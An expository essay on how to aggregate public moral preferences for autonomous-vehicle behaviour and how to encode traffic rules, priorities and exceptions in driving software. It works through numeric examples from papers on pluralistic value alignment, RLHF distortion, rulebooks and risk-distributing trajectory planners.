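People only need to agree on the direction of their preferences to settle easy cases. If everyone prefers to save more people and to save the young, a car can spare three children and hit one old man. But if it must choose between saving two old men and saving one child, the answer depends on the relative strength of the two preferences, which differs between countries. A worldwide average would give Japan and France the same answer, which might match neither country's view. Someone therefore has to decide whose answers to average before any vote takes place.

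People's answers also depend on which options researchers offer. In the Moral Machine data, the preference for staying on course was the weakest of the nine preferences. Yet *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites a survey in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake hard by default, whether or not this produced the most well-being. The Moral Machine website could not offer that option because the cars in its scenarios had failed brakes.

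### From the greatest agreement to the worst-off view

An averaged model has one built-in way of dealing with disagreement. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa et al., 2022) lets the decision-maker choose how to deal with it when combining people's value systems. Each value system records how far a person thinks each action promotes or demotes each value, on a scale from −1 to 1, and how strongly the person prefers one value to another, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference.

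The consensus is whatever set of grades has the smallest distance to everyone's own grades. For a single comparison between two values, the distance is

U_p = (sum over people of w × |own grade − consensus grade|^p)^(1/p),

where *w* is the person's weight. The parameter *p* controls how much large disagreements count. When *p* is 1, the consensus minimises total disagreement, which the researchers call the utilitarian solution. As *p* grows, the largest disagreements matter more. In the limit, where *p* is infinite, the consensus minimises the single largest disagreement, which they call egalitarian.

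Suppose a cyclist, a parent and a courier rate their preference for safety over travel time at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and their ratings have equal weight.

| *p* | Consensus | Total disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Infinite | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

When *p* is 1, the consensus is the middle grade, which would be the same without the courier. When *p* is 2, it is the average. When *p* is infinite, it is halfway between the two extremes, so the courier is no further from it than the cyclist is.

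The infinite setting is vulnerable to exaggeration. If the courier claims a grade of 0, the consensus falls to 0.45, which puts travel time ahead of safety even though two of the three people strongly prefer safety. With *p* at 1, the consensus would stay at 0.8. The infinite setting also ignores people's weights, so if the participants were countries weighted by population, the smallest would count as much as the largest.

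The researchers connect the egalitarian setting with John Rawls's principle of judging a society by how its worst-off members fare. But the person whose opinion is furthest from the consensus may not be the worst off. On the road, the egalitarian setting helps the courier, who risks arriving late, even though the cyclist risks injury. An authority that wanted to protect vulnerable people would have to measure harm instead of disagreement.

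Combining the comparisons one by one can also produce a consensus that isn't an ordering. Suppose one person ranks safety above time above comfort, a second ranks time above comfort above safety, and a third ranks comfort above safety above time. With *p* at 1, the consensus ranks safety above time, time above comfort, and comfort above safety. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) also gives a formula for combining positions in a ranking. For these three people, it would put every value in second place, producing a tie instead of a cycle.

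They applied the method to survey data on Europeans' values and to a Dutch municipality's consultation on energy policy. For the consultation, policymakers and a panel of 45 citizens drew up six policy options, and residents divided 100 points among them. With such data, a decision-maker can see how much each step towards the minority reduces agreement with the majority. Choosing *p* is still an ethical decision, and if people disagree about that too, a further procedure is needed to settle it.

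### Why pooled comparisons can fail people on average

Developers who train a language model on human comparisons usually pool everyone's answers and fit one reward model to them. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show that this method can serve people poorly on average, and not only minorities.

They assume that each option has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person. When people compare two options, they choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their utilities multiplied by a single number β, which is unrelated to the list of weights in the voting system. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose what is better for them. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility it could have achieved to the average utility it did achieve.

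Comparisons understate strong preferences. With β at 5, a person who gains 0.1 from an option chooses it 62 per cent of the time, while a person who gains 1 chooses it 99.3 per cent of the time. The second person has ten times as much at stake, but her choices are only about four times as far from an even split.

Suppose 100 residents compare wide and narrow passes. For 19 cyclists, a wide pass has a utility of 1 and a narrow one 0. The other 81 only drive, and for them a narrow pass has a utility of 0.1, because it saves a little time, and a wide one 0. The narrow pass wins 50.5 per cent of the pooled comparisons, so a system that follows them passes narrowly. This gives an average utility of 0.081, whereas wide passes would have given 0.19, about 2.3 times as much.

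Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. For β = 5 this is about 2.53, and for large β it is close to β/2. More data does not help, because even infinitely many pooled comparisons would look the same whichever option the minority urgently needed. If people supply several comparisons each, a method might detect the minority from the pattern of each person's answers. But it could beat the bound only by sometimes favouring an option that loses to every other in direct comparison, much as a planner might insist on wide passes after the narrow pass had won the vote.

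The usual method, with a single reward model, does worse than this. For large β its distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the minimum. When developers also limit how far training may move the model from its original behaviour, as they normally do, distortion can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses three answers. Most people like the first best, like the second a little and get nothing from the third, while a tiny minority likes only the third. The first answer appears in most comparisons and usually wins. Because of its few devoted supporters, the third does slightly better against the first than the second does, and so receives a higher reward than the second. If the original model hardly ever produces the first answer, training can only shift the model between the other two, and it favours the third, which almost nobody wants.

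An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does not fit a reward model. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in direct comparisons, and its distortion never exceeds the bound above. These results describe worst cases, so they do not show how badly existing language models serve their users. They also assume that one can compare a cyclist's utility with a motorist's on a single scale, which many economists would dispute.

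### Testing a speed limit against safety and travel time

One can ask whether a rule serves a value people hold, instead of asking them to choose between outcomes. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) describes a formal test for this. It models the world as a set of states and the actions that lead from one state to another. A norm changes what an action leads to, as a 20 per cent income tax changes how much money a person has after payday. A value assigns each step between states a number from −1 to 1, which is positive if the new state is better.

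The alignment of a norm with a value is the average of these numbers over every step of every path that is possible under the norm:

alignment(n, v) = (sum over all paths and steps of Prf_v(state before, state after)) / (total number of steps).

Suppose a car arrives at a school street at 50 kilometres an hour. The street has two stretches, and the car can drive each at 30 or 50. Slowing from 50 to 30 is worth 0.6 for safety and −0.2 for travel time. Speeding up from 30 to 50 is worth −0.6 for safety and 0.2 for travel time. Keeping the same speed is worth 0 for both.

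| Speed on the two stretches | Safety, total | Travel time, total |
|---|---|---|
| 30, then 30 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 50, then 30 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 30, then 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50, then 50 | 0 | 0 |

A limit of 50 permits all four paths, which have eight steps in total. Its alignment is 1.2/8 = 0.15 with safety and −0.4/8 = −0.05 with travel time. A limit of 30 permits only the first path, so its alignment is 0.6/2 = 0.3 with safety and −0.2/2 = −0.1 with travel time.

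To choose between two norms, one subtracts their alignments. The lower limit's alignment is 0.15 higher for safety and 0.05 lower for travel time. If the two values count equally, the lower limit has an overall alignment of 0.1, compared with 0.05 for the higher limit. The lower limit is better aligned overall whenever safety has more than a quarter of the total weight.

The table also shows a weakness in how the example describes states. Driving the first stretch at 30 and the second at 50 scores the same as driving both at 50, although the children on the first stretch were safer. When preferences depend only on the current speed, gains and losses along a path cancel, so only the start and end affect the score. A designer can avoid this by including the total risk so far in each state's description.

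Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that counting every path equally is another simplification. If nine drivers in ten choose 50 on each stretch when the limit allows it, the higher limit's alignment with safety drops from 0.15 to 0.03. Equal weighting would also give a path on which the car hits a child as much weight as an uneventful one. They suggest weighting paths by probability where it is known, which a traffic authority would need to do.

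Which rule best promotes a value can depend on how that value is defined. In one example, two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma under no tax, a tax of a third of all winnings, or a graduated tax that takes nothing from small winnings and more from large ones. If equality means a small relative gap between the players' winnings, the graduated tax promotes it best whenever one player always makes the same move. The tax of a third does no better than no tax, because it leaves the relative gap unchanged. Under more moderate definitions of equality, usually none of the three options was better than another. Similarly, "safety" could mean fewer deaths overall or protection for those most at risk, and each definition might favour a different speed limit.

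The best traffic code is the subset of proposed norms with the highest alignment for the group and its values. Finding it is harder than choosing one limit, because twenty proposals have over a million subsets, and each norm changes what the others achieve, so adding up the alignments of single norms does not work. Sierra and colleagues pose this as an open question.

The test also needs a group's preferences, so it still requires combining judgements. The order of combination can change the result. Suppose three residents rate lowering the limit from 50 to 30 for its effects on safety and travel time, respectively, as 0.6 and −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, and 0.5 and −0.9. If each resident first averages their two ratings, the results are 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The median is 0, so the group is indifferent. If the group first takes the median rating for each value, it gets 0.5 for safety and −0.2 for travel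 time, which average 0.15 in favour of the lower limit. Averaging at both stages would avoid the discrepancy.

### Whether majority opinion can justify a principle

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair object that majority opinion about dilemmas is not an ethical justification. For example, visitors to the Moral Machine website tended to spare people of high social status, but that preference does not make an executive's life worth more than a homeless person's. Visitors also preferred to spare the young, whereas the German ethics commission rejected choosing victims by age. One would need an argument about age to show that the commission was wrong, however many people disagree with it.

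*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) asks how anyone would know that a system's decision is moral. If the test is agreement with survey responses, a system can pass by reproducing a prejudice that is common among the respondents.

One defence of voting is that it reduces error. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in careless answers to cancel out, and they quote an argument by Conitzer and colleagues that individual moral mistakes may also cancel out when many people's judgements are combined. Averaging reduces the mistakes that people make independently and in different directions, but it does not remove a prejudice that most people share, and a larger sample only measures that prejudice more precisely.

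The answers may not reflect considered views either. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* built ethical profiles of individual respondents from only 51,122 of the 1.3 million, excluding those who had not answered all 13 dilemmas or had answered more than once. It also ignored gender, fitness and social status, because the ethical theories it compared do not distinguish between people on those grounds.

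*The Relativistic Car* explains that cultural differences make the objection more pressing. If two cultures disagree about an action, a moral relativist can hold that it is right for members of one and wrong for members of the other. Under universalism, the action is either right for both or wrong for both, so at least one culture is mistaken, and a survey cannot reveal which. Relativism gives surveys more authority, but even a relativist must decide which society's beliefs count when a French car drives through Germany.

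There is still a good case for asking the public. Cyclists know better than most engineers what a close pass is like, so their answers may reveal a harm that engineers overlooked. Pedestrians and cyclists also bear risks from cars they did not choose to buy, which gives them a claim to be heard whether or not they are right. *The Relativistic Car* also points out that the way people justify a car's behaviour in accidents affects whether customers accept it and how governments regulate it.

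The objection and this case are compatible if public opinion counts as evidence but does not settle the question. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* defends a position of this kind, in which deliberation seeks coherence between public attitudes and competing ethical principles. Survey results would count for more where reasonable people disagree, and for less where there is an ethical consensus against the majority's preference. On this view, a government could take account of the public's wish to save more lives and disregard its wish to save high-status people, but it would have to justify the difference with reasons other than the survey results.

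### What deliberation, experts and legislators can offer

A survey records what people choose, while a deliberation also lets them hear why others choose differently. A motorist who mildly prefers narrow passes may change his mind after listening to a cyclist, and the 19 cyclists who lost the vote could explain how much more they had at stake, which is information that pooled comparisons lose. Deliberation can also change the options, as the Dutch panel did by helping to write the energy policies before other residents assessed them. However, a panel of 45 people is small and may leave out the group a policy harms, and confident speakers may dominate it.

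Experts can supply facts that discussion alone cannot, such as how much more likely a vehicle is to kill a child at 50 kilometres an hour than at 30. Philosophers and lawyers can find contradictions in a set of principles and explain what follows from each. But expertise about injuries does not determine how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to prevent one, and the experts are not elected. The weight given to an expert commission's recommendations should therefore depend on its arguments, which other people can check.

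Legislators have the power to bind people who disagree, and voters can remove them. They also work under constitutions that protect individuals against majorities, a protection that averaged weights and online polls lack. A law therefore has authority over a manufacturer even if the law is mistaken. The German parliament, for example, turned part of the ethics commission's report into binding rules. However, legislators often agree on wording such as "careful and competent" because it postpones their disagreement, and engineers must then choose the numerical values themselves.

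Ideally, researchers, the public and legislatures would each do the part they do best. To set the distance a car must keep from a cyclist, researchers would estimate how injuries fall as the gap widens, a panel of cyclists and drivers would discuss how much delay is reasonable, and a legislature would choose the figure. Cyclists who thought 1.5 metres too little could then find the rule and campaign to change it. That would be much harder if the distance were calculated by averaging the preferences of a million people.

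## Ranking rules and allowing exceptions in driving software

After a legislature decides how much room a car must give a cyclist, engineers must make the car follow that limit along with every other traffic rule and any ethical principles. Sometimes no available manoeuvre satisfies all of them, so the software needs rules precise enough to test and a way to decide which rule to break.

### Writing a safe distance as a formula

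German traffic regulations require drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. An engineer can work out how far that is by comparing the two stopping distances:

d_safe = v × t + v² / (2a) − u² / (2b)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *t* is its reaction time and *a* is the hardest braking it can count on. The speed and hardest braking of the vehicle ahead are *u* and *b*. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) behind a van travelling at 15. If the car reacts in half a second and both vehicles can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 10 + 25 − 14.1 = 20.9 metres. If worn tyres limit the car's braking to 5 metres per second squared, the distance rises to 35.9 metres.

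To make this a rule that a program can check, researchers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds over time. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the German rule as an example. In words, its formula is:

always (if another vehicle precedes the car, the gap between them exceeds d_safe)

A program can test a planned trajectory against this formula moment by moment. According to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), traffic rules mostly need the word "always", while descriptions of dangerous situations rely more on "eventually" and "until". *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) notes that some researchers use a version of the logic that also measures how well a trajectory satisfies a rule. A car that cannot comply can then choose the smaller breach, such as a gap of 15 metres behind the van, which is 5.9 metres too short,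 over a gap of 5 metres, which is 15.9 metres too short.

The formula settles questions that the regulation leaves open. When both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and brake equally well, their stopping distances cancel and the formula requires only 10 metres. German driving schools teach learners to leave half their speed in kilometres per hour as a gap in metres, which would be 36 metres here. Somebody has to decide whether a computer with quick reactions may follow as closely as the formula allows, even if it alarms the people in the van. The word "always" is also too strict, because another car can cut in and make the gap too small through no fault of the car behind. The engineer therefore has to allow some time to restore it.

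According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, nobody had published a comprehensive set of formal traffic rules as of 2020. By 2024, researchers had formalised selected German rules for motorways, dual carriageways and junctions. These formulas can be used to check whether a car has broken a rule, but not to decide which rule to break if two conflict. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) mentions a project on Queensland's overtaking rules that handles exceptions and conflicts by giving some rules priority over others.

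### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) develop this idea into a general method, which they used on the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives every possible trajectory a score of zero or more, which measures how badly the trajectory violates that rule.

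How an engineer defines the score matters most when the car has to break the rule. For a limit of 45 kilometres an hour, the score could be 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. But once the car had to speed for a moment, slowing down again would not lower its score. Scoring the time spent above the limit makes the car keep that time short, and multiplying the time by the greatest excess speed also keeps the car from going much too fast. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car brakes as hard as it can even when it cannot avoid hitting someone.

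A rulebook's order of priority may be partial. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranking rule that it violates less. If the order is total, the software compares two trajectories on the highest-ranking rule on which they differ. Unlike the trip's CP-net, a rulebook can therefore rank driving slowly past children above giving a cyclist extra room. It also doesn't exclude any trajectory, so the car has a least bad one to follow even when every option is terrible.

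### Crossing a solid line to pass a cyclist

Censi and colleagues demonstrate the method with a car that has to get past a stationary vehicle. Their rules give different results for a moving cyclist. Suppose the car is behind a cyclist on a town street with a solid center line and no oncoming traffic. The car has four possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Room short of 1.5 m | Distance over the line | Held up |
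|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cyclist | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Pass inside the lane | 0.6 m | 0 | No |
| Cross the line slightly | 0 | 0.6 m | No |
| Cross the line further | 0 | 1.1 m | No |

Censi and colleagues give the highest priority to not getting stuck behind the cyclist. The car crosses the line slightly if leaving the cyclist enough room ranks second, but if not crossing the line ranks second, it stays in its lane and passes with only 0.9 metres to spare.

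Getting past the cyclist matters less than getting past a parked van, because the cyclist is moving and the car can follow, so an engineer might rank progress lower. The three rules can be ranked in six orders. The last column of the table shows what happens under each order if another car is approaching in the other lane. In that case, a rule against collisions, ranked above the other three, eliminates both trajectories that cross the line.

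| Priorities, highest first | Road clear | Car approaching |
|---|---|---|
| Room, line, progress | Follow | Follow |
| Line, room, progress | Follow | Follow |
| Room, progress, line | Cross slightly | Follow |
| Progress, room, line | Cross slightly | Pass inside the lane |
| Line, progress, room | Pass inside the lane | Pass inside the lane |
| Progress, line, room | Pass inside the lane | Pass inside the lane |

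Two of these rulebooks make the car cross the line slightly when the road is clear, but when another car approaches, one makes it wait and the other makes it pass too close to the cyclist. An inspector who tested them only on an empty road would not find the difference. The table also shows that the car breaks a rule only if somebody has ranked progress above that rule. Following the cyclist breaks neither of the other two rules, so the exception saves the passenger time but does not prevent any harm. The case for crossing would be much stronger if the cyclist had fallen and was lying in the lane.

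Strict priority can be too rigid. Without the 1.5-metre cut-off, a car that ranked the cyclist's room above staying on its side of the line would move another half metre into the opposite lane to give the cyclist another half metre, however little the cyclist needed it. Censi and colleagues therefore allow engineers to combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. The car can then trade these rules off against each other, but higher ranks still take strict priority over lower ones.

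Engineers can also complete an unfinished rulebook by ranking two unranked rules or by adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that these changes, like merging rules of equal rank, never reverse a preference that the rulebook already contained. An authority could therefore publish a short rulebook with the most important priorities and leave manufacturers to fill in the rest. The proof does not cover a new rule placed higher up. If the car later needs a rule about horses, adding it at the bottom would preserve the existing preferences but would not keep a rider safe, because every other rule would take priority over it.

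The company's software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. The only priority they regard as settled is that human safety comes first. They think public regulations adopted after an informed debate, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability.

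In one experiment, researchers simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 metres ahead of the car, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. At 9.5 metres per second and with limited braking, the car needed about 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle ahead at a higher speed. That priority protects the manufacturer in court but puts the people in the crash at greater risk.

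### Distributing risk among road users

Giving a cyclist more room than the law requires shifts some of the risk to the car's passenger and oncoming traffic. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, present planning software that takes account of this. At each time step, it generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each one poses to each road user:

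risk = probability of a collision × harm from the collision.

A neural network that predicts where other road users will go supplies the probabilities. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and represents the chance of a serious injury, which the researchers estimated from American crash data. It depends on how much the collision changes a person's velocity. For road users A and B, with masses *m* and speeds *v* and an angle α between their directions, the change for A is

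Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α).

If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 5, with a combined cyclist and bicycle weight of 90 kilograms, the cyclist's velocity changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. The harm model also treats people who are not inside a vehicle separately. It ignores property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

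The software first applies a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and the car can stay behind, the car stays behind. Only when every trajectory fails does the software choose among the failures, and it then considers risk alone and ignores comfort and speed. Otherwise it adds up costs for risk, comfort and progress, and takes the trajectory with the lowest total. The cost of risk combines four principles:

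- the average risk to everyone involved should be low;
- the differences between people's risks should be small;
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer should be small, however unlikely it is;
- the risk to people who created the danger should count for somewhat less.

The principles can conflict. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist closely or with a wide gap while another car approaches. The risks below are in units of 1 in 10,000.

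| Pass | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 0.4 |
| Wide | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 0.5 |

The narrow pass has the lower average risk and its greatest possible harm is smaller, but it puts all the risk on the cyclist. Giving the principles equal weights does not balance them, because the greatest harm is not weighted by probability and so is thousands of times larger than the other two numbers. To shrink it, Geisslinger and colleagues raise it to a power γ of at least 1. If γ is 1, the greatest harm alone determines the choice, and the car passes narrowly. If γ is 14, the total cost is 4.03 for the narrow pass and 3.81 for the wide one, so the car passes widely. Choosing γ is therefore an ethical decision, even though γ looks like a technical setting.

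The printed formula for the responsibility principle is faulty because it divides the sum of the risks by the number of road users but does not divide the discount for responsibility. With four road users, each person's risk has a weight of 0.25. A discount of 0.3 for a pedestrian who stepped out illegally would give her risk a weight of 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, so this part of the cost function would fall as her risk rose. Dividing the discount by the number of road users as well would correct this and fit the stated aim that the software should never seek to endanger such people for no benefit.

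A corrected discount would still be troubling. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage people from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop, but they concede that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger. The model also ignores age, so a child who ran into the road from behind a parked car would get the same discount as a reckless adult, even though Dutch courts, as noted earlier, almost never hold a young child's carelessness against the child.

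The researchers tested the software in 2,000 simulated scenarios from towns, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and the researchers designed others to be dangerous. They compared their planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" one that ignored risk. In the 100 riskiest cases for each group, their planner put the car at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at significantly lower risk. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car's occupants, because a collision hurts them more.

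The crashes that actually occurred in the simulation support this less clearly. Total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. They also left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. The principle's effect on how pedestrians behave, one of the main arguments for it, remains untested.

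The simulation used equal weights only as an example. Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus to set the weights and the maximum acceptable risk, and they plan to study what users prefer. They also consider user choice important, which could bring back the ethical knob that Reed and colleagues reject. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) proposes a decision model for hazardous situations and lists value-laden terms that still need a technical definition. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that can switch whose risk it minimises, for instance from the car's to another road user's. This could help a regulator see who gains and loses under each setting, but it does not show which setting is fair.

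### When people accept a broken rule

Both methods require someone to decide in advance when a rule may give way. *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017) proposes that a system should instead reason about the values a rule serves and use them to justify obeying or breaking it. For example, the rule against crossing a solid line protects oncoming traffic, so there is less reason to stay behind a fallen cyclist when the opposite lane is visibly empty. People seem to reason like this easily. Awad and colleagues mention a rule against vehicles in a park, which nobody would apply to an ambulance or a wheelchair, although the rule might wrongly allow a drone.

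They studied queue-jumping to learn how people make such exceptions. In 2020 they recruited 407 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant judged scenarios about one kind of queue (12 at a deli, 7 at a bathroom or 6 at airport security) and rated the consequences of each exception.

An appendix gives the average answers for each scenario and appears to count every refusal as 1. If so, acceptance at the deli varied widely.

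| Person who wants to go first | Accepted by |
|---|---|
| A diabetic who urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| A diner who has dropped his spoon | 85% |
| A diner who wants more tap water | 56% |
| A diner who wants to buy another soda | 31% |
| A new customer who wants a sandwich | 21% |

No simple rule explains these answers. If people let someone skip the queue only when that person did not want its main service, they would have refused the diabetic, and nearly all would have accepted the diner who wanted water. Of all the ratings, the one about everybody doing the same correlated most strongly with the judgements. Awad and colleagues conclude that people often follow rules by quick habit, but consider consequences and what everyone could agree to when deciding whether to make an exception.

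The correlation does not prove this, since people may rate an action's consequences as worse because they already disapprove of it. Asking people about consequences before asking for their judgements made no detectable difference to those judgements in any of the 25 scenarios. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already considered the consequences without prompting, but the result would be the same if thinking about consequences had no influence on their judgements.

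They found that the queue-jumper's benefit had no effect, but they were comparing people who had judged the same scenario. Those who rated the benefit higher were no more likely to approve. Need could still make a difference between scenarios, and the diabetic's need was presumably why so many people let him go first.

In the researchers' extended CP-net, called an SEP-net, features of the scenario can affect people's preferences either through their estimates of the consequences or directly. For example, people judged queue-jumping at the airport differently from queue-jumping at the deli or the bathroom, as if some of them simply applied a rule against it at the airport. In the simplest version, each estimate counts as a vote for the answer most common among people who gave similar estimates, and the majority wins.

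This version predicted 78.7 per cent of the answers correctly. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, did equally well, although the paper's abstract describes the new model as more accurate than standard approaches. Guessing the more common answer to each scenario would have been right about 72 per cent of the time, based on figures in the appendix. The SEP-net also learned separately from the answers about each reason, so the test does not show that it could handle a reason missing from its training data. The researchers had set out to capture the human ability to judge such new reasons.

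### From queues to roads

The question about everybody doing the same applies more literally to driverless cars than to diners, because a company that programs an exception, such as crossing a solid line, makes it for every car it runs. If 3,000 cars each cross a line once a day, they do so more than a million times a year. If each crossing carries a one in a million chance of a head-on collision, the company should expect about one a year. An exception that looks harmless at a single junction may therefore be unacceptable as a policy.

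People considered the downsides for others, and they probably do so for driving too. This matches the consultation responses that Reed and colleagues studied, in which people would let a car exceed the speed limit for safety but not because a passenger asked.

Queueing differs from driving in other ways. A person who jumps a queue causes a small delay that everyone can see, while a car that breaks a rule usually causes no harm but very occasionally kills someone. The diner can ask the people in front of him for permission, which they can refuse, but a pedestrian on the pavement has no chance to refuse before a car mounts the kerb. The SEP-net also started from each participant's own estimates of the consequences. A car has to make these estimates itself, and its exceptions will be no better than its estimates.

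### Checking a language model's decisions

Language models can read a traffic code as written and respond to situations that nobody has listed, which may make them suited to handling exceptions. A developer could put the rules into the model's instructions and ask it what to do, but *SanDRA* warns that the model may interpret the rules ambiguously and that this approach relies on implicit reasoning. Its system therefore checks a language model's driving decisions against formal traffic rules using reachability analysis, which calculates where the car and other road users could be in the next few moments.

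Suppose the model decides to keep its speed while the car is 15 metres behind the slower van. The check rejects the decision because the gap is less than 20.9 metres, whatever reasoning the model produces. This is close to the modular design that Rossi and Mattei want, with written limits around a learned system. The check can enforce only rules that somebody has formalised, so it does little to enforce a duty such as due care. It would also reject mounting the pavement to make way for an ambulance unless an engineer had included that exception. The language model's flexibility helps only with choices that the formal rules already permit.

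None of this work provides much evidence from public roads. Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner only in simulation. Although nuTonomy used rulebooks on its cars, Censi and colleagues illustrate them with a few planned manoeuvres and give no figures for crashes or violations on the road. The results show that software can follow a chosen order of rules or reduce estimated risks, but not that this makes streets safer.

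### Predictability and discretion

Other road users have to anticipate an exception as well as benefit from it. Drivers approaching a solid line expect nobody to cross it and choose their speed accordingly. An engineer can specify that the car may cross only when no one is close enough to be relying on the rule, so that the exception violates nobody's expectations.

Suppose the car passes a cyclist at 10 metres per second, the cyclist is doing 5, and the car needs to gain 20 metres between leaving its lane and returning. This takes 4 seconds, in which the car covers 40 metres and an oncoming car doing 14 metres per second covers 56. The car therefore needs a clear view of at least 96 metres, plus a safety margin, and an inspector can test whether it ever crosses with less. Such a condition works less well for pavements, because people may step out of a doorway without looking, and the car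 can't see them before they do.

Strict obedience can also surprise people. Most drivers expect a car to go round a broken-down van, and they may run into the back of a car that stops and waits instead. They need the car to make the exceptions a competent driver would make, in the same circumstances each time.

The risk-distributing planner has trouble with this because small changes in its estimates can reverse its choice. In the earlier example with γ at 14, the chance of hitting the oncoming car was 5 in 10,000, and the planner chose the wide pass around the cyclist. If the estimate rises to 6 in 10,000, the cost of the wide pass rises from 3.81 to 4.48, and the planner chooses the narrow pass. The cyclist cannot see the estimate, so he cannot tell which pass to expect. A minimum passing distance of 1.5 metres, enforced before the software compares costs, would at least guarantee him that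 much room.

A rulebook makes the car's decisions easier for a court to check than the risk planner does. The car can record which rule it broke, by how much, and which higher-ranking rule it was following instead. If the record shows that the car crossed a line by 0.6 metres to avoid a person lying in the road, the court can compare that with the published priorities and the video. With the risk planner, the court would also have to reconstruct the probabilities that a neural network produced at that moment. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that an explicit risk limit makes the car's behaviour more transparent to the public. The limit itself is transparent, but people also need to know how accurately the car estimates the risks it compares with that limit.

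Regulators could combine the methods by setting the main priorities and exceptions themselves and letting the planner distribute risk only among trajectories that satisfy them. They would need to test cars in situations where plausible priorities lead to different behaviour, such as the cyclist with a car approaching. They could also require companies to report how often their fleets use each exception, because frequent use may mean that the exception's condition is too loose or that the road needs changing.

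This arrangement gives up some of the benefits of discretion. An authority might let a driverless car mount the kerb at walking pace for an ambulance if the whole stretch of pavement is visible and empty. But if the vehicle behind is an ordinary car taking a badly injured passenger to hospital, the exception does not apply, and the driverless car will stay where it is unless a person authorises it to move.
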